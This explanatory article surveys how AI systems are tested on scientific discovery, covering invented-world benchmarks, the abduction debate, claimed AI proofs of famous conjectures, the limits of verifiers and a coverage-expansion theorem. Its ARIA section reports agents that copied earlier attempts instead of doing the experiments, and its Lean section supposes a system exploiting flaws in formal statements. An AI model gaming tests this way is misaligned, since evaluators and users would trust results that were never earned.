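| Cause and effect | All but 1 | All |
| Ecology | At most 3 | At most 3 |
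| Physics | At most 3 | At most 3 |
| Genetics | At most 3 | At most 3 |

In ecology, physics and genetics, there were some rules that no model found. Total scores rose considerably over the six months before the test, so the table shows results only as of mid-2026.

The results are good evidence that a model can design experiments and infer rules it wasn't given, but the scoring is generous. Like pass@k, counting the best of three runs favours models that succeed only sometimes. A model that found every rule in 30% of its runs would get a perfect score about 66% of the time. ARIA also didn't penalize wrong rules. A theory with five correct rules and ten false ones would have scored the same as one with only the five correct rules, even though a scientist given the longer list wouldn't know which rules were correct.

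Language models from the Gemini and GPT families counted the correct rules, and people checked many of the results. In early runs, some agents looked for records of previous attempts instead of doing experiments, so ARIA had to isolate the runs from one another to prevent copied answers from being counted as discoveries.

ARIA keeps the rules secret so that they don't end up in future training data. This is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from judging how new the rules are. A rule might differ from anything on Earth and still be a small change to a familiar one, so finding it could be a matter of recombining known ideas. ARIA also warns that worlds designed with help from language models may suit language models.

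### A physics without acceleration

In Zhang's study from July 2026, models had to infer the laws of an imaginary world without doing experiments, using only 10 to 12 observations described in everyday words.

In the simplest world, force equals mass times velocity:

$$F=mv$$

In ordinary physics, force equals mass times acceleration, so an object under a steady push keeps speeding up if nothing resists it. In the imaginary world, the object moves at full speed as soon as the push begins and stops as soon as it ends. One observation describes a block moving at full pace the instant a steady pull begins. The models couldn't use words such as "velocity", "mass" or "friction", even to say that an idea didn't apply.

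Each attempt had four stages. The model inferred rules from the observations, restated them precisely, used them to make numerical predictions about new situations, and checked its own work for mistakes. Each stage began in a new session, where the model received only the final text of earlier stages. Zhang set the criteria in advance. Two language models judged the answers, and a person settled their disagreements if there were too many.

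Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made five attempts in this world, and six of the 15 passed. Claude and GPT-5.5 inferred the right rules every time. Claude failed twice because it distorted a rule while restating it. GPT-5.5 got all the physics right but failed three times because its rules were repetitive or poorly organized. Gemini inferred the right rules only once and otherwise defaulted to ordinary physics. Judged on physics alone, nine of the 15 attempts passed.

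This world is somewhat familiar, though. Textbooks often summarize Aristotle's view of motion as speed being proportional to force, and an object pulled through thick syrup behaves in much the same way. Zhang's second world was Aristotle's physics itself, which is mostly described as a mistake in the models' training data. Again, six of 15 attempts passed.

No attempt passed in the third world, where every directly measurable quantity shrinks by 1% per second. No process such as friction causes the loss, which affects movement, heat, rotation and orbits alike. The models had inferred at least part of this unfamiliar rule, since they almost always predicted the right direction of change, but they often got the amount wrong because they used equations from ordinary physics. *OMEGA* found something similar in mathematics, where models kept using a practised method on problems that required a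 different one.

The final review rarely caught these errors. In the $F=mv$ world, six attempts contained a physics mistake, and in five of them the model reported none. Across all three worlds, models missed their errors in at least two-thirds of the attempts that had any. If no one knew a world's laws, a model's claim to have checked its theory would be weak evidence that the theory was correct.

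The study is small, with five attempts per model in each world. Claude and GPT models also served as the judges, while Gemini, which did worst in the $F=mv$ world, did not. This could have favoured Claude and GPT, although human review of disagreements reduces the risk. Zhang also found that judges that were reliable in one world weren't necessarily reliable in another.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

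The tests above require the model to state a law, but a model can make accurate predictions without representing the law that produced its data. Keyon Vafa and colleagues at Harvard and MIT showed this in a 2025 experiment, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, which The Algorithmic Bridge describes in *Harvard and MIT Study*.

They trained a network with 109 million parameters on the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. All the paths followed Newton's law of gravity, by which the force between two bodies depends on their masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the distance $r$ between them:

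$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

The network predicted the planets' paths almost perfectly, but when the researchers had it predict the forces on the planets, it was badly wrong. The formula that described its predicted forces was nonsensical and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. If the network had learned a wrong law, the same formula should have fit every sample.

This is understandable, because predicting a planet's path requires no information about force. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with a force. A network that has learned to continue ellipses can also predict the path, and nothing in its training on paths would push it to learn more. The data fits both a general law of gravity and a collection of rules for particular cases. The difference matters in new situations such as tides and falling apples, where Newton's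 law still applies but a rule for continuing ellipses does not.

Vafa and colleagues also gave three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, information about orbits in their prompts. These models also predicted paths well but produced strange force laws, even though Newton's law appeared many times in their training text. So a model can fail to apply a law from its training data to numbers that follow that law.

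The Algorithmic Bridge concludes that such models are inherently ill-equipped to find robust laws. The experiment does show that accurate predictions are weak evidence that a model has found the underlying law, but one small network and three models from 2025 can't support so broad a claim. The later results with Albert also count against it, at least for models that can run experiments and must state their rules. Other kinds of AI system do recover explicit laws from data. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI Feynman, a formula search that recovered equations that appear in Richard Feynman's physics lectures.

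### Do language models lack abduction?

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished three kinds of inference. *Deduction* derives consequences from a rule. *Induction* infers a general rule from many cases. *Abduction* proposes a new hypothesis to explain something surprising. For example, nineteenth-century astronomers found that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and they proposed that an unseen planet, Vulcan, was pulling on it. This hypothesis was wrong, and general relativity later explained the shift without another planet.

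Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that language models can do the first two but are "structurally incapable" of the third. His main example is the discovery of general relativity.

He argues first that Einstein had little data to work from. When Einstein started in 1907, Newton's theory fitted almost every measurement, and astronomers attributed the exception to an unseen planet they called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. It might have added a planet, but its errors would not have led it to rebuild the theory of space and time.

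Deduction couldn't have filled the gap, because it needs premises to start from. Zahavy accepts that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's physical assumptions. It might even avoid his worst detour. In 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but rejected them, because they wrongly believed that the equations contradicted Newton's law for weak gravity. Correcting this mistake took two years. Zahavy thinks an AI system could find such a mistake by systematically trying different sets of assumptions, but it would first need the assumption that gravity and acceleration are equivalent.

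Einstein got that idea by imagining a person falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity. Zahavy argues that this depended on a physical sense of what falling is like, and that a language model has only words. He proposes connecting AI systems to simulated worlds where they can act, for example by cutting an elevator's cable to see what happens inside.

The first step assumes the system learns from measurements. A language model learns from text, and by 1907 physicists had written a good deal about conflicts between their theories. Zahavy himself thinks an AI system could notice that a constant speed of light is incompatible with Newton's absolute time. Such a contradiction can prompt a new hypothesis even if every measurement fits the old theory.

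The claim that language models can't do abduction at all is hard to reconcile with the experiments. Albert's models proposed hypotheses about unfamiliar worlds, tested them and found correct rules. Claude and GPT-5.5 worked out $F=mv$ from a dozen observations in all ten attempts. Zahavy also says that the ARC puzzles, which require inferring a hidden rule from two to five examples, already test the step from observation to explanation. Language models can now solve many of these puzzles, and neither the puzzles nor the experiments required a body or a sense of falling.

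The results neither support nor refute a narrower version of the argument, that language models can't choose their own problems or invent concepts a field doesn't yet have, because no test described here required either. Every test supplied a question and either relevant observations or instruments to make them. The models also had good reason to believe that a short list of rules would explain everything. Einstein, by contrast, had to decide for himself that a successful theory of gravity needed replacing. He also needed a concept of curved spacetime that physics didn't yet have, though mathematicians had already developed the geometry.

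Shalyt and colleagues agree with Zahavy that many of the great advances in twentieth-century physics came from neither induction nor deduction, but disagree about what AI lacks. They sort discoveries into three rough categories: (A) new solutions and predictions, such as a better weather forecast; (B) new laws, such as Kepler's; and (C) new principles or mathematical frameworks, such as calculus and general relativity. They find AI contributions in the first two categories but none in the third.

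Shalyt and colleagues don't attribute this to a lack of creativity, since AI systems have produced unexpected solutions to open problems in mathematics. A large enough search turns up many new ideas, but someone has to judge which ones are worth years of work, such as the decade or so Einstein spent on relativity. They think the best physicists have an intuition for this but rarely write it down, so models have little text to learn it from. They also argue that training pushes models towards what most experts believe, while a revolutionary idea looks wrong to most experts at first.

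If Zahavy is right, a language model should fail to come up with the right hypothesis, whereas Shalyt and colleagues' explanation predicts that it will come up with many hypotheses and fail to pick the good one. Albert's results fit the second explanation better, because the models did find correct rules. But they can't confirm it, because the scoring ignored wrong rules and so didn't measure whether the models could tell good hypotheses from bad ones. Penalizing wrong rules would be a simple improvement. The failures in Zhang's third world fit neither explanation well, because there the models mostly had trouble keeping familiar physics out of their calculations.

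Shalyt and colleagues recommend both invented worlds and the 1911 test, partly because these tests could show whether AI is what limits the discovery of new theories. If AI systems rediscovered old theories and worked out invented laws but still produced no new theory of the real world, the remaining theories might be too complicated to find or impossible to test by experiment. Nobody can draw that conclusion yet, because no model has found all the rules in all five of Albert's worlds, and the models trained on old text are too weak to make the 1911 test meaningful.

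## New mathematics, science and designs, and how they are checked

When a problem has a known answer, a researcher can withhold it from the model and then compare the model's attempt with it. When a problem is thought to be open, someone has to check the attempt another way and also find out whether the problem had already been solved.

### Erdős problems that already had solutions

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of Erdős's problems and made progress on eleven more. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*, Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the answers. Weil deleted his post, and OpenAI researchers acknowledged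 that the model had not produced new proofs.

A check for correctness would not have exposed this mistake, because a correct proof may already have been published. A claim of discovery also needs a literature search. Storyboard18 reports that by January 2026, several more Erdős problems had moved from open to solved with help from AI. Models made progress by themselves on some and again found earlier research on others.

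### Points one unit apart

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of one unit, each inner point has four neighbours at that distance, which makes about two pairs per point. In a grid with a spacing of one fifth, two points are one unit apart if they are five steps apart along a grid line, or three steps along one axis and four along the other, because $3^2+4^2=5^2$. Each inner point then has 12 such neighbours, which makes about six pairs per point.

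Finer grids can give still more pairs per point, but the number grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so that the total is at most $n^{1+o(1)}$, where $o(1)$ stands for a number that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. As OpenAI describes the result, the model's proof constructs arrangements with at least

$$n^{1+\delta}$$

pairs for infinitely many values of $n$, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number. The proof gave no value for $\delta$, but the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin showed that 0.014 works. With that exponent, the guaranteed number of pairs per point doubles only when $n$ becomes about $3\times10^{21}$ times larger. Nobody could confirm such an improvement by counting pairs in a drawing, so checking it means checking a proof.

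TensorFeed, a small news site, names Sawin and the Fields medallist Tim Gowers as the people who verified the proof. Sawin's refinement supports this, since he had to work through the argument to extract a number from it. The known tools came from another field, number theory, according to PixelMind AI's *OpenAI's Reasoning Model Disproves an 80-Year-Old Erdős Conjecture Using Number Theory*. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* mentions that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman had once tried to disprove the conjecture and failed, so experts had not simply overlooked the question. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told The Washington Post that a general model, not fine-tuned for mathematics, produced the solution without human input, though only OpenAI is in a position to know that.

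### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

Levent Alpöge, a Harvard mathematician who also works for Anthropic, announced in July 2026 that the company's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller set out in 1939. The conjecture is about maps made of polynomials, such as

$$(x,y)\mapsto(x+y^2,\;y).$$

This map has a polynomial inverse, $(u,v)\mapsto(u-v^2,\;v)$, which undoes it. The original map's *Jacobian determinant*, which measures how much it stretches areas near each point, is 1 everywhere. Keller conjectured that any polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere has a polynomial inverse.

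A counterexample is a short list of polynomials. Anyone with a computer algebra program can calculate the determinant and confirm that two different inputs give the same output, which rules out an inverse. This check doesn't require trusting the model or understanding how it found the polynomials.

The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* quotes the mathematician Andrew Blumberg as saying that the counterexample "tells us essentially nothing". His reasoning is that there are a lot of polynomials, and machines can check them more easily than people can. He is right that a single counterexample explains less than a proof, but machines can't check all the candidates. Three polynomials of degree up to seven in three variables have 360 coefficients between them. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about $10^{172}$ combinations,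 so something has to guide the search towards promising ones.

### What a verifier adds to a search

Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is correct. By the formula for pass@k, the chance that 5,000 independent attempts include at least one correct answer is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{5000}\approx99.3\%.$$

A perfect verifier finds it, but an imperfect one is much less useful. If a share $p$ of the attempts is correct, and the verifier accepts a share $a$ of the correct answers and a share $b$ of the wrong ones, then the share of accepted answers that are correct is

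$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}.$$

The next table applies this to the 5,000 attempts, about five of which are correct, and assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer.

| Wrong answers that the verifier accepts | Wrong answers accepted, on average | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 50 | 9% |
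| 1 in 10 | 500 | 1% |

Even if a verifier rejects 99% of wrong answers, 91% of the answers it accepts in this example are wrong. Correct attempts are rarer on harder problems, so the verifier has to reject a larger share of wrong answers. Rejecting correct answers does less damage. If a verifier never accepts a wrong answer but rejects half of the correct ones, the user needs only about twice as many attempts.

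A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first check's mistakes. If two independent checks each accept 1% of wrong answers, only 0.01% of wrong answers pass both. This raises the share of accepted answers that are correct from 9% with one check to 91% with two. But AI judges that share a training history may all make the same mistake. If half of the wrong answers that pass the first check would also pass every later one, adding more checks can't raise the share above about 17%.

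The attempts may not be independent either. A model that cannot solve a problem will fail all 5,000 attempts, and a verifier that accepts 1% of wrong answers will pass about 50 of them.

### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity and pressure of a fluid change. For roughly 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, for instance by reaching infinite speed within a finite time. The question is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving it. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 8 September 2026) announced that an internal OpenAI system had proved that such a breakdown can occur.

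The method was a very large search. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the agents took about 88 hours, and writing and checking the proof in Lean took another 17. In the proof, the breakdown comes from a vortex that forms and intensifies.

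The proof adds an external force to the fluid, designed to make the flow break down. Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI* explains that this caused controversy because mathematicians mainly want to know whether a flow can break down without one. The Clay institute's official statement of the problem does allow a smooth external force, so a proof can meet the terms of the prize without settling the unforced case.

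How much of the proof was new to the model is also in dispute. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this, but Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out that anonymized data from the two men's use of its products had helped improve its models, although it thought this unlikely. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the two approaches appeared different. If the men's unpublished work did reach the training data, then the data contained part of the answer before it was published.

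Lean accepted the formal proof, but a month later a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that it doesn't correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks that the Lean code probably solves the problem and that the paper contains something else. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. If so, Lean has checked only one, and referees still need to check the one that people can read. The Clay institute has described the problem as "apparently" solved and awaits a full review.

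### 722 manuscripts on 372 problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a much larger collection of results from an unreleased model. Some news reports counted 372 results and others counted 722 manuscripts. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that OpenAI grouped the 722 manuscripts into 372 families, or about two manuscripts per family. A family can contain a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs.

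Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) gathered the release's other figures in *On mass-produced math*. Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026) gives the count used to calculate the share with Lean proofs.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems given to the model | About 4,000 |
| Families of results | 372 |
| Families that claim a full solution | 63%, or about 234 |
| Families that claim a special case | 27%, or about 100 |
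| Families whose result is a counterexample | 78 |
| Manuscripts released | 722 |
| Manuscripts withdrawn within a day or so | 3 |
| Other manuscripts revised | 14 |
| Remaining manuscripts with a main result proved in Lean | 300 of 719, or 42% |

If each family answers one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems and claimed full solutions to about 6%. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems on which the model failed. OpenAI has not done so, so it is unclear whether the model gave up on them or wrote confident but false proofs. Someone without a verifier could trust the model's proofs if it gave up whenever it failed to find one, but if it always wrote a proof, about nine in ten would be wrong on problems like these.

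A sign error caused all three withdrawals. It invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The 14 revisions included repaired proofs and corrected claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Errors can spread further than the sign error did. Leech and colleagues describe a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results from the same release that nobody had confirmed.

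Only three of the 722 manuscripts have been withdrawn, but others may contain errors that no one has found yet. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a formal proof. Sutherland expects that most of the release is correct or fixable, and that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

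The best-known result is about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all have real part ½. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in thin regions along the strip's edges, which narrow further up the strip. The new proof rules out every zero with a real part above 7/8 and, by symmetry, every one below 1/8, which together cover a quarter of the strip. It follows that the number of primes below $x$ differs from the predicted number by at most roughly $x^{7/8}$. Lean accepted the proof, and an outside check reproduced this. The formal statement is only nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, so Leech and colleagues think a trick is unlikely.

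This result didn't follow the usual procedure, which took about three hours of computing per result on average, at the level of OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro service. According to Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか*, an OpenAI spokesperson told Scientific American that almost all the results came from one agent and one prompt, and that some took several attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland's advice to treat the claim about single agents as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not how many attempts came before it or how much people helped.

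### The claims of October and November

Results came faster during the rest of the autumn. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions, a disproof of a common assumption about how fast algorithms can be, and a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, is well defined. The Yang–Mills result is part of another Millennium problem. OpenAI is withholding its 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists considers it, so outsiders can't yet assess it.

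On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, with no conventional paper. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checking programs, and every step passed. Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps that he says he isn't yet expert in.

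On the same day, he and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can reach infinite speed without any external force. That would answer the question OpenAI's proof left open. But according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, the paper depends on a numerical certificate that the two had not yet released.

Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of a 1979 conjecture by Leslie Valiant about which formulas computers can evaluate efficiently. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that Anthropic's version passed three independently written checkers but finds no documented full human review. Around the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still counted three withdrawn manuscripts from the October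 release, and more than half of the proofs had no Lean version. None of the Millennium claims had official recognition.

### A formula, an antenna and an algorithm

A smaller example from early 2026 comes from physics. Gluons are the particles that carry the force holding atomic nuclei together, and physicists use quantities called amplitudes to predict how they scatter. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) describes a preprint by OpenAI and physicists from four institutions on a class of amplitudes that physicists had long assumed to be zero in the simplest approximation. The preprint shows that these amplitudes are not zero when the particles' momenta line up in a particular way. The physicists had worked out small cases by hand, GPT-5.2 guessed a general formula, and an internal OpenAI model proved it.

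People supplied the theory and the small cases, but the formula was new. No particle collider can test it, because it applies to momenta that are complex numbers or belong to a mathematical space with two time dimensions. The check is a calculation within accepted theory, so the result is closer to the mathematical cases than to a laboratory discovery. Anthropic calls the result genuinely new but asks how far the method generalizes.

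In 2006 NASA launched three small satellites, the Space Technology 5 mission, with an antenna designed by an evolutionary algorithm. The program generated wire shapes, simulated how each would radiate, and kept and varied the best ones over many rounds. Engineers then checked the design by building the antenna and measuring it before it flew. It looks like a bent paper clip, a shape an engineer probably would not have drawn. The program had no earlier designs to learn from and needed only a way to vary shapes and a simulator accurate enough to rank them. A search with a good verifier can therefore produce a strange and useful design without generalizing from training data.

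An algorithm is also a design, and a proof can verify only part of what its users want. The fast Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and phones, radar and medical scanners depend on it. For $n$ measurements it takes about $n\log n$ steps. On 24 November OpenAI published a method that, according to Root.cz, needs only about

$$n\sqrt{\log n}$$

steps, with the main claims proved in Lean. These formulas describe how the number of steps grows and leave out constant factors. Suppose each step of the new method took ten times as long. With logarithms to base 2, it would overtake the old method only when $\sqrt{\log n}$ exceeds 10, which means more than $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, measurements. No device could store that many. The true factor may be much smaller, but people will have to run the algorithm on real hardware to find out.

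### What each kind of verifier leaves unchecked

Formal proof is the strongest general check in these cases, but it has a gap at the beginning. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement at the top of the file, and a person has to judge whether that statement expresses the original problem. Small differences matter. Take the claim that for any two whole numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$(a-b)+b=a.$$

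This is obviously true. But Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so $3-5$ is defined as 0, and $(3-5)+5$ equals 5, not 3. Someone who carelessly wrote the claim with natural numbers could get a valid disproof of the formal version, even though the claim they meant is true. An AI system searching for any proof that Lean accepts may exploit such an error without anyone intending it.

Leech and colleagues note that four days after the October release, nobody had confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. According to Hindustan Times, the same was true of Alpöge's two proofs in late November. Understanding AI overlooks the possibility of a mismatch when it claims that the Riemann proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs. The risk of a mismatch is small for a famous problem with a short statement, and James Maynard, a mathematician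 at Oxford, put his confidence in the Riemann proof at 98% or 99%. The risk is larger for an obscure problem whose formal version needs pages of new definitions.

Experts can judge what Lean can't, including whether a result is interesting and whether its author has credited earlier work, but their review is slow and they make mistakes. First Proof, the collection of problems whose solutions mathematicians had not yet posted, held its first round in February 2026. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that models such as GPT-5.2 Pro produced confidently worded proofs for all ten problems, two of which held up under expert review. OpenAI entered a newer internal model and used expert feedback, but its own count of probably correct proofs varied between five and six, and mathematicians found possible gaps in at least one of the six. OpenAI acknowledges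 in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish on these problems without expert review.

Experts must also understand a paper to review it. The mathematician Melissa Lee writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague found one of his favourite problems in the October release and couldn't understand the solution.

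Lee also asked an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to judge the release, and it called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". This verdict doesn't help much without another check, because a model may reject an argument just because it is unfamiliar.

UQ, the set of 500 unanswered Stack Exchange questions, systematically uses AI judges to check answers. Its validators use a model to judge whether an answer is factually and logically sound, and whether the original question can be reconstructed from it. They repeat these judgments and combine them, for example by requiring a unanimous vote. Nie and colleagues justified the approach with an experiment on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, in which models' accuracy at judging other models' answers rose faster with capability than their accuracy at answering. The same models and prompts also worked on a small set of Stack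 Exchange questions that had answers.

The best model's answers passed the validators on 15% of the questions, or about 75 of the 500. When Nie and colleagues published, human reviewers were at an early stage of checking these answers and had confirmed some as correct. The pass rate alone is weak evidence of how many are right. It would be about 15% if 3% of the model's answers were correct and the validators also passed about 12% of the wrong ones, and then only a fifth of the passing answers would be correct. It would also be about 15% if 12% were correct and the validators also passed about 3% of the wrong ones, but then four fifths would be correct. UQ therefore uses a public website to send the answers that pass to human experts, who can judge whether they are correct.

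| Verifier | Example | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Direct computation | Jacobian counterexample | Whether someone already knew the answer, and why it works |
| Formal proof | Zeta function result | Whether the formal statement matches the problem, and whether the written paper gives the same proof |
| Building or experiment | NASA's antenna | Performance in conditions that nobody tested |
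| Expert review | First Proof | Errors that reviewers overlook, and papers that they can't follow |
| AI judge | UQ | Errors that the judge shares with the model, and its accuracy on questions without answers |

### New ideas or a wide search

Mathematicians disagree about whether the new results go beyond existing knowledge or come from a very wide search through known methods. When the October results were released, Scientific American wrote that it would take months to tell whether the proofs contain important new ideas or are "mostly mash-ups of existing techniques" (quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026).

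An earlier release supports the second view. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from the summer of 2026, presents ten proofs by an early version of its model Astra. According to OpenAI, none of the problems had seen progress on the main result for at least a decade. Experts then told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. People had therefore supplied more of the solution than the announcement suggested, though this doesn't make the proofs wrong. The search was also cheap enough to run on many problems. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, notes that each solution cost less than $2,000 and that OpenAI didn't disclose how many other problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve.

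The proof about the zeta function also builds on known methods. According to Leech and colleagues, its stated contribution is to make two existing methods of comparison compatible. Yet the number theorist Frank Calegari called the outcome a strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Both descriptions can be true, because finding an overlooked combination of known methods extends what people know.

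A stronger claim for the first view is that the systems have begun to develop their own methods. Root.cz's article points out that many of the late-November results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors (tables of numbers with any number of dimensions), and concludes that AI is now creating general mathematical tools. This would go beyond combining methods already in the training data. But the results were only days old, and experts had not yet traced the framework's origin.

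The models may also be choosing some of the questions. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that parts of the October release answer questions so specific, or so contrary to what experts expected, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI did not respond when the magazine asked about this. None of the tests with withheld answers required a model to choose its own problem, so a documented case of a model doing so would be evidence of an ability those tests didn't measure.

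The proof of the Riemann hypothesis should eventually be the best evidence. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize such problems partly because they expect the solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If they were right, the proof's 17 million lines of code contain one or the other. But they may have been wrong, as they seem to have been about the weaker result in October, and known methods may reach further than experts believed. Mathematicians can't tell yet, because the code is too long and rough for anyone to have worked out its main ideas.

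## Whether supervision on checkable tasks carries over to novel ones

If nobody can check a model's answer to a new task, the best remaining reason to trust it may be that people trained the model on tasks they could check. That is a good reason only if the training carries over to the new task. Lang and colleagues prove that it must carry over under certain conditions, for the case they call coverage expansion, in which a student model performs well on inputs its supervisor left unlabelled.

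### The coverage-expansion theorem

The supervisor in their example is the crude rule described earlier, which here sorts film reviews by the words "incredible" and "horrible". The reviews it labels, rightly or wrongly, form the *labelled set* $S$, and the rest form the *unlabelled set* $T$. No review is in both sets, so importance weighting can't help, and many rules that agree on $S$ disagree on $T$.

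The theorem narrows these rules down using *neighbours*. Here, two reviews are neighbours if one is a paraphrase of the other. A student is *robust* at a review if it gives the same label to the review and all its neighbours. Suppose "a dreadful film" has no training label, while its paraphrase "a horrible film" is labelled negative. A robust student that calls "a dreadful film" positive must also call "a horrible film" positive, which contradicts the training label. A robust student that fits its training labels well therefore can't make many mistakes of this kind.

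The number of mistakes such a student can make depends on the *expansion constant* $c$, which measures how well the unlabelled reviews connect to the labelled ones. For any set of unlabelled reviews that the student might get wrong, the set's neighbours must make up a share of the correctly labelled reviews that is at least $c$ times the set's share of the unlabelled ones. With $c=0.8$, a set containing 10% of the unlabelled reviews must have neighbours making up at least 8% of the correctly labelled ones. Similarly, the unlabelled reviews that the student gets right must have enough neighbours among the wrongly labelled reviews. These requirements don't apply to sets below a minimum size, $q$.

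The bound follows in a few lines if the student is robust everywhere and $q=0$. Consider only reviews with the same correct label, such as the negative ones. Let $\alpha$ be the supervisor's error rate on $S$, $d$ the share of $S$ on which the student disagrees with the supervisor, and $e$ the student's error rate on $T$. The student's mistakes on $T$ force it to be wrong on at least a share $ce$ of the correctly labelled reviews. Its correct answers on $T$ force it to be right on at least a share $c(1-e)$ of the wrongly labelled ones. It disagrees with the supervisor in both cases, so

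$$d\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,c\,e+\alpha\,c\,(1-e),$$

which rearranges to

$$e\ \le\ \frac{d-c\alpha}{c(1-2\alpha)}.$$

Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 10% of the labelled reviews and the student disagrees with it on 12%. A perfect student would disagree only on the 10% that the supervisor got wrong.

| Expansion constant $c$ | Highest possible error on unlabelled reviews |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.5% |
| 0.8 | About 6% |
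| 0.5 | 17.5% |
| 0.2 | About 63% |
| Below about 0.13 | No guarantee |

With $c=0.8$, the student is guaranteed to do better on the unlabelled reviews than its supervisor did on the labelled ones. The guarantee is better than a coin toss only when $c$ is above 0.24, so with $c=0.2$ it is worse. The theorem no longer applies once $c$ drops to about 0.13, because it requires $d<c(1-\alpha)$.

A developer who hopes to progress from easy tasks to hard ones could also apply the theorem repeatedly. Suppose each student labels the next set of tasks for a new student, and each new student's disagreement rate is two percentage points above the error rate of its labels. With $c=0.8$ at every step, the bound falls from 6% towards 4%. With $c=0.5$, it rises from 17.5% to about 33% at the second step, and the theorem gives no guarantee at the third. Progress over many steps is therefore possible in principle,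 but only if every step is well connected to the one before.

A novel task with no labelled neighbours has $c=0$, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it. The problem of colouring the plane has many paraphrases, but all of them are unanswered too. A model might still succeed on such a task, because the theorem's conditions are sufficient for success but not necessary. AI systems have proved conjectures that had no labelled neighbours in any obvious sense, and the reason to believe those results was that people could check the proofs.

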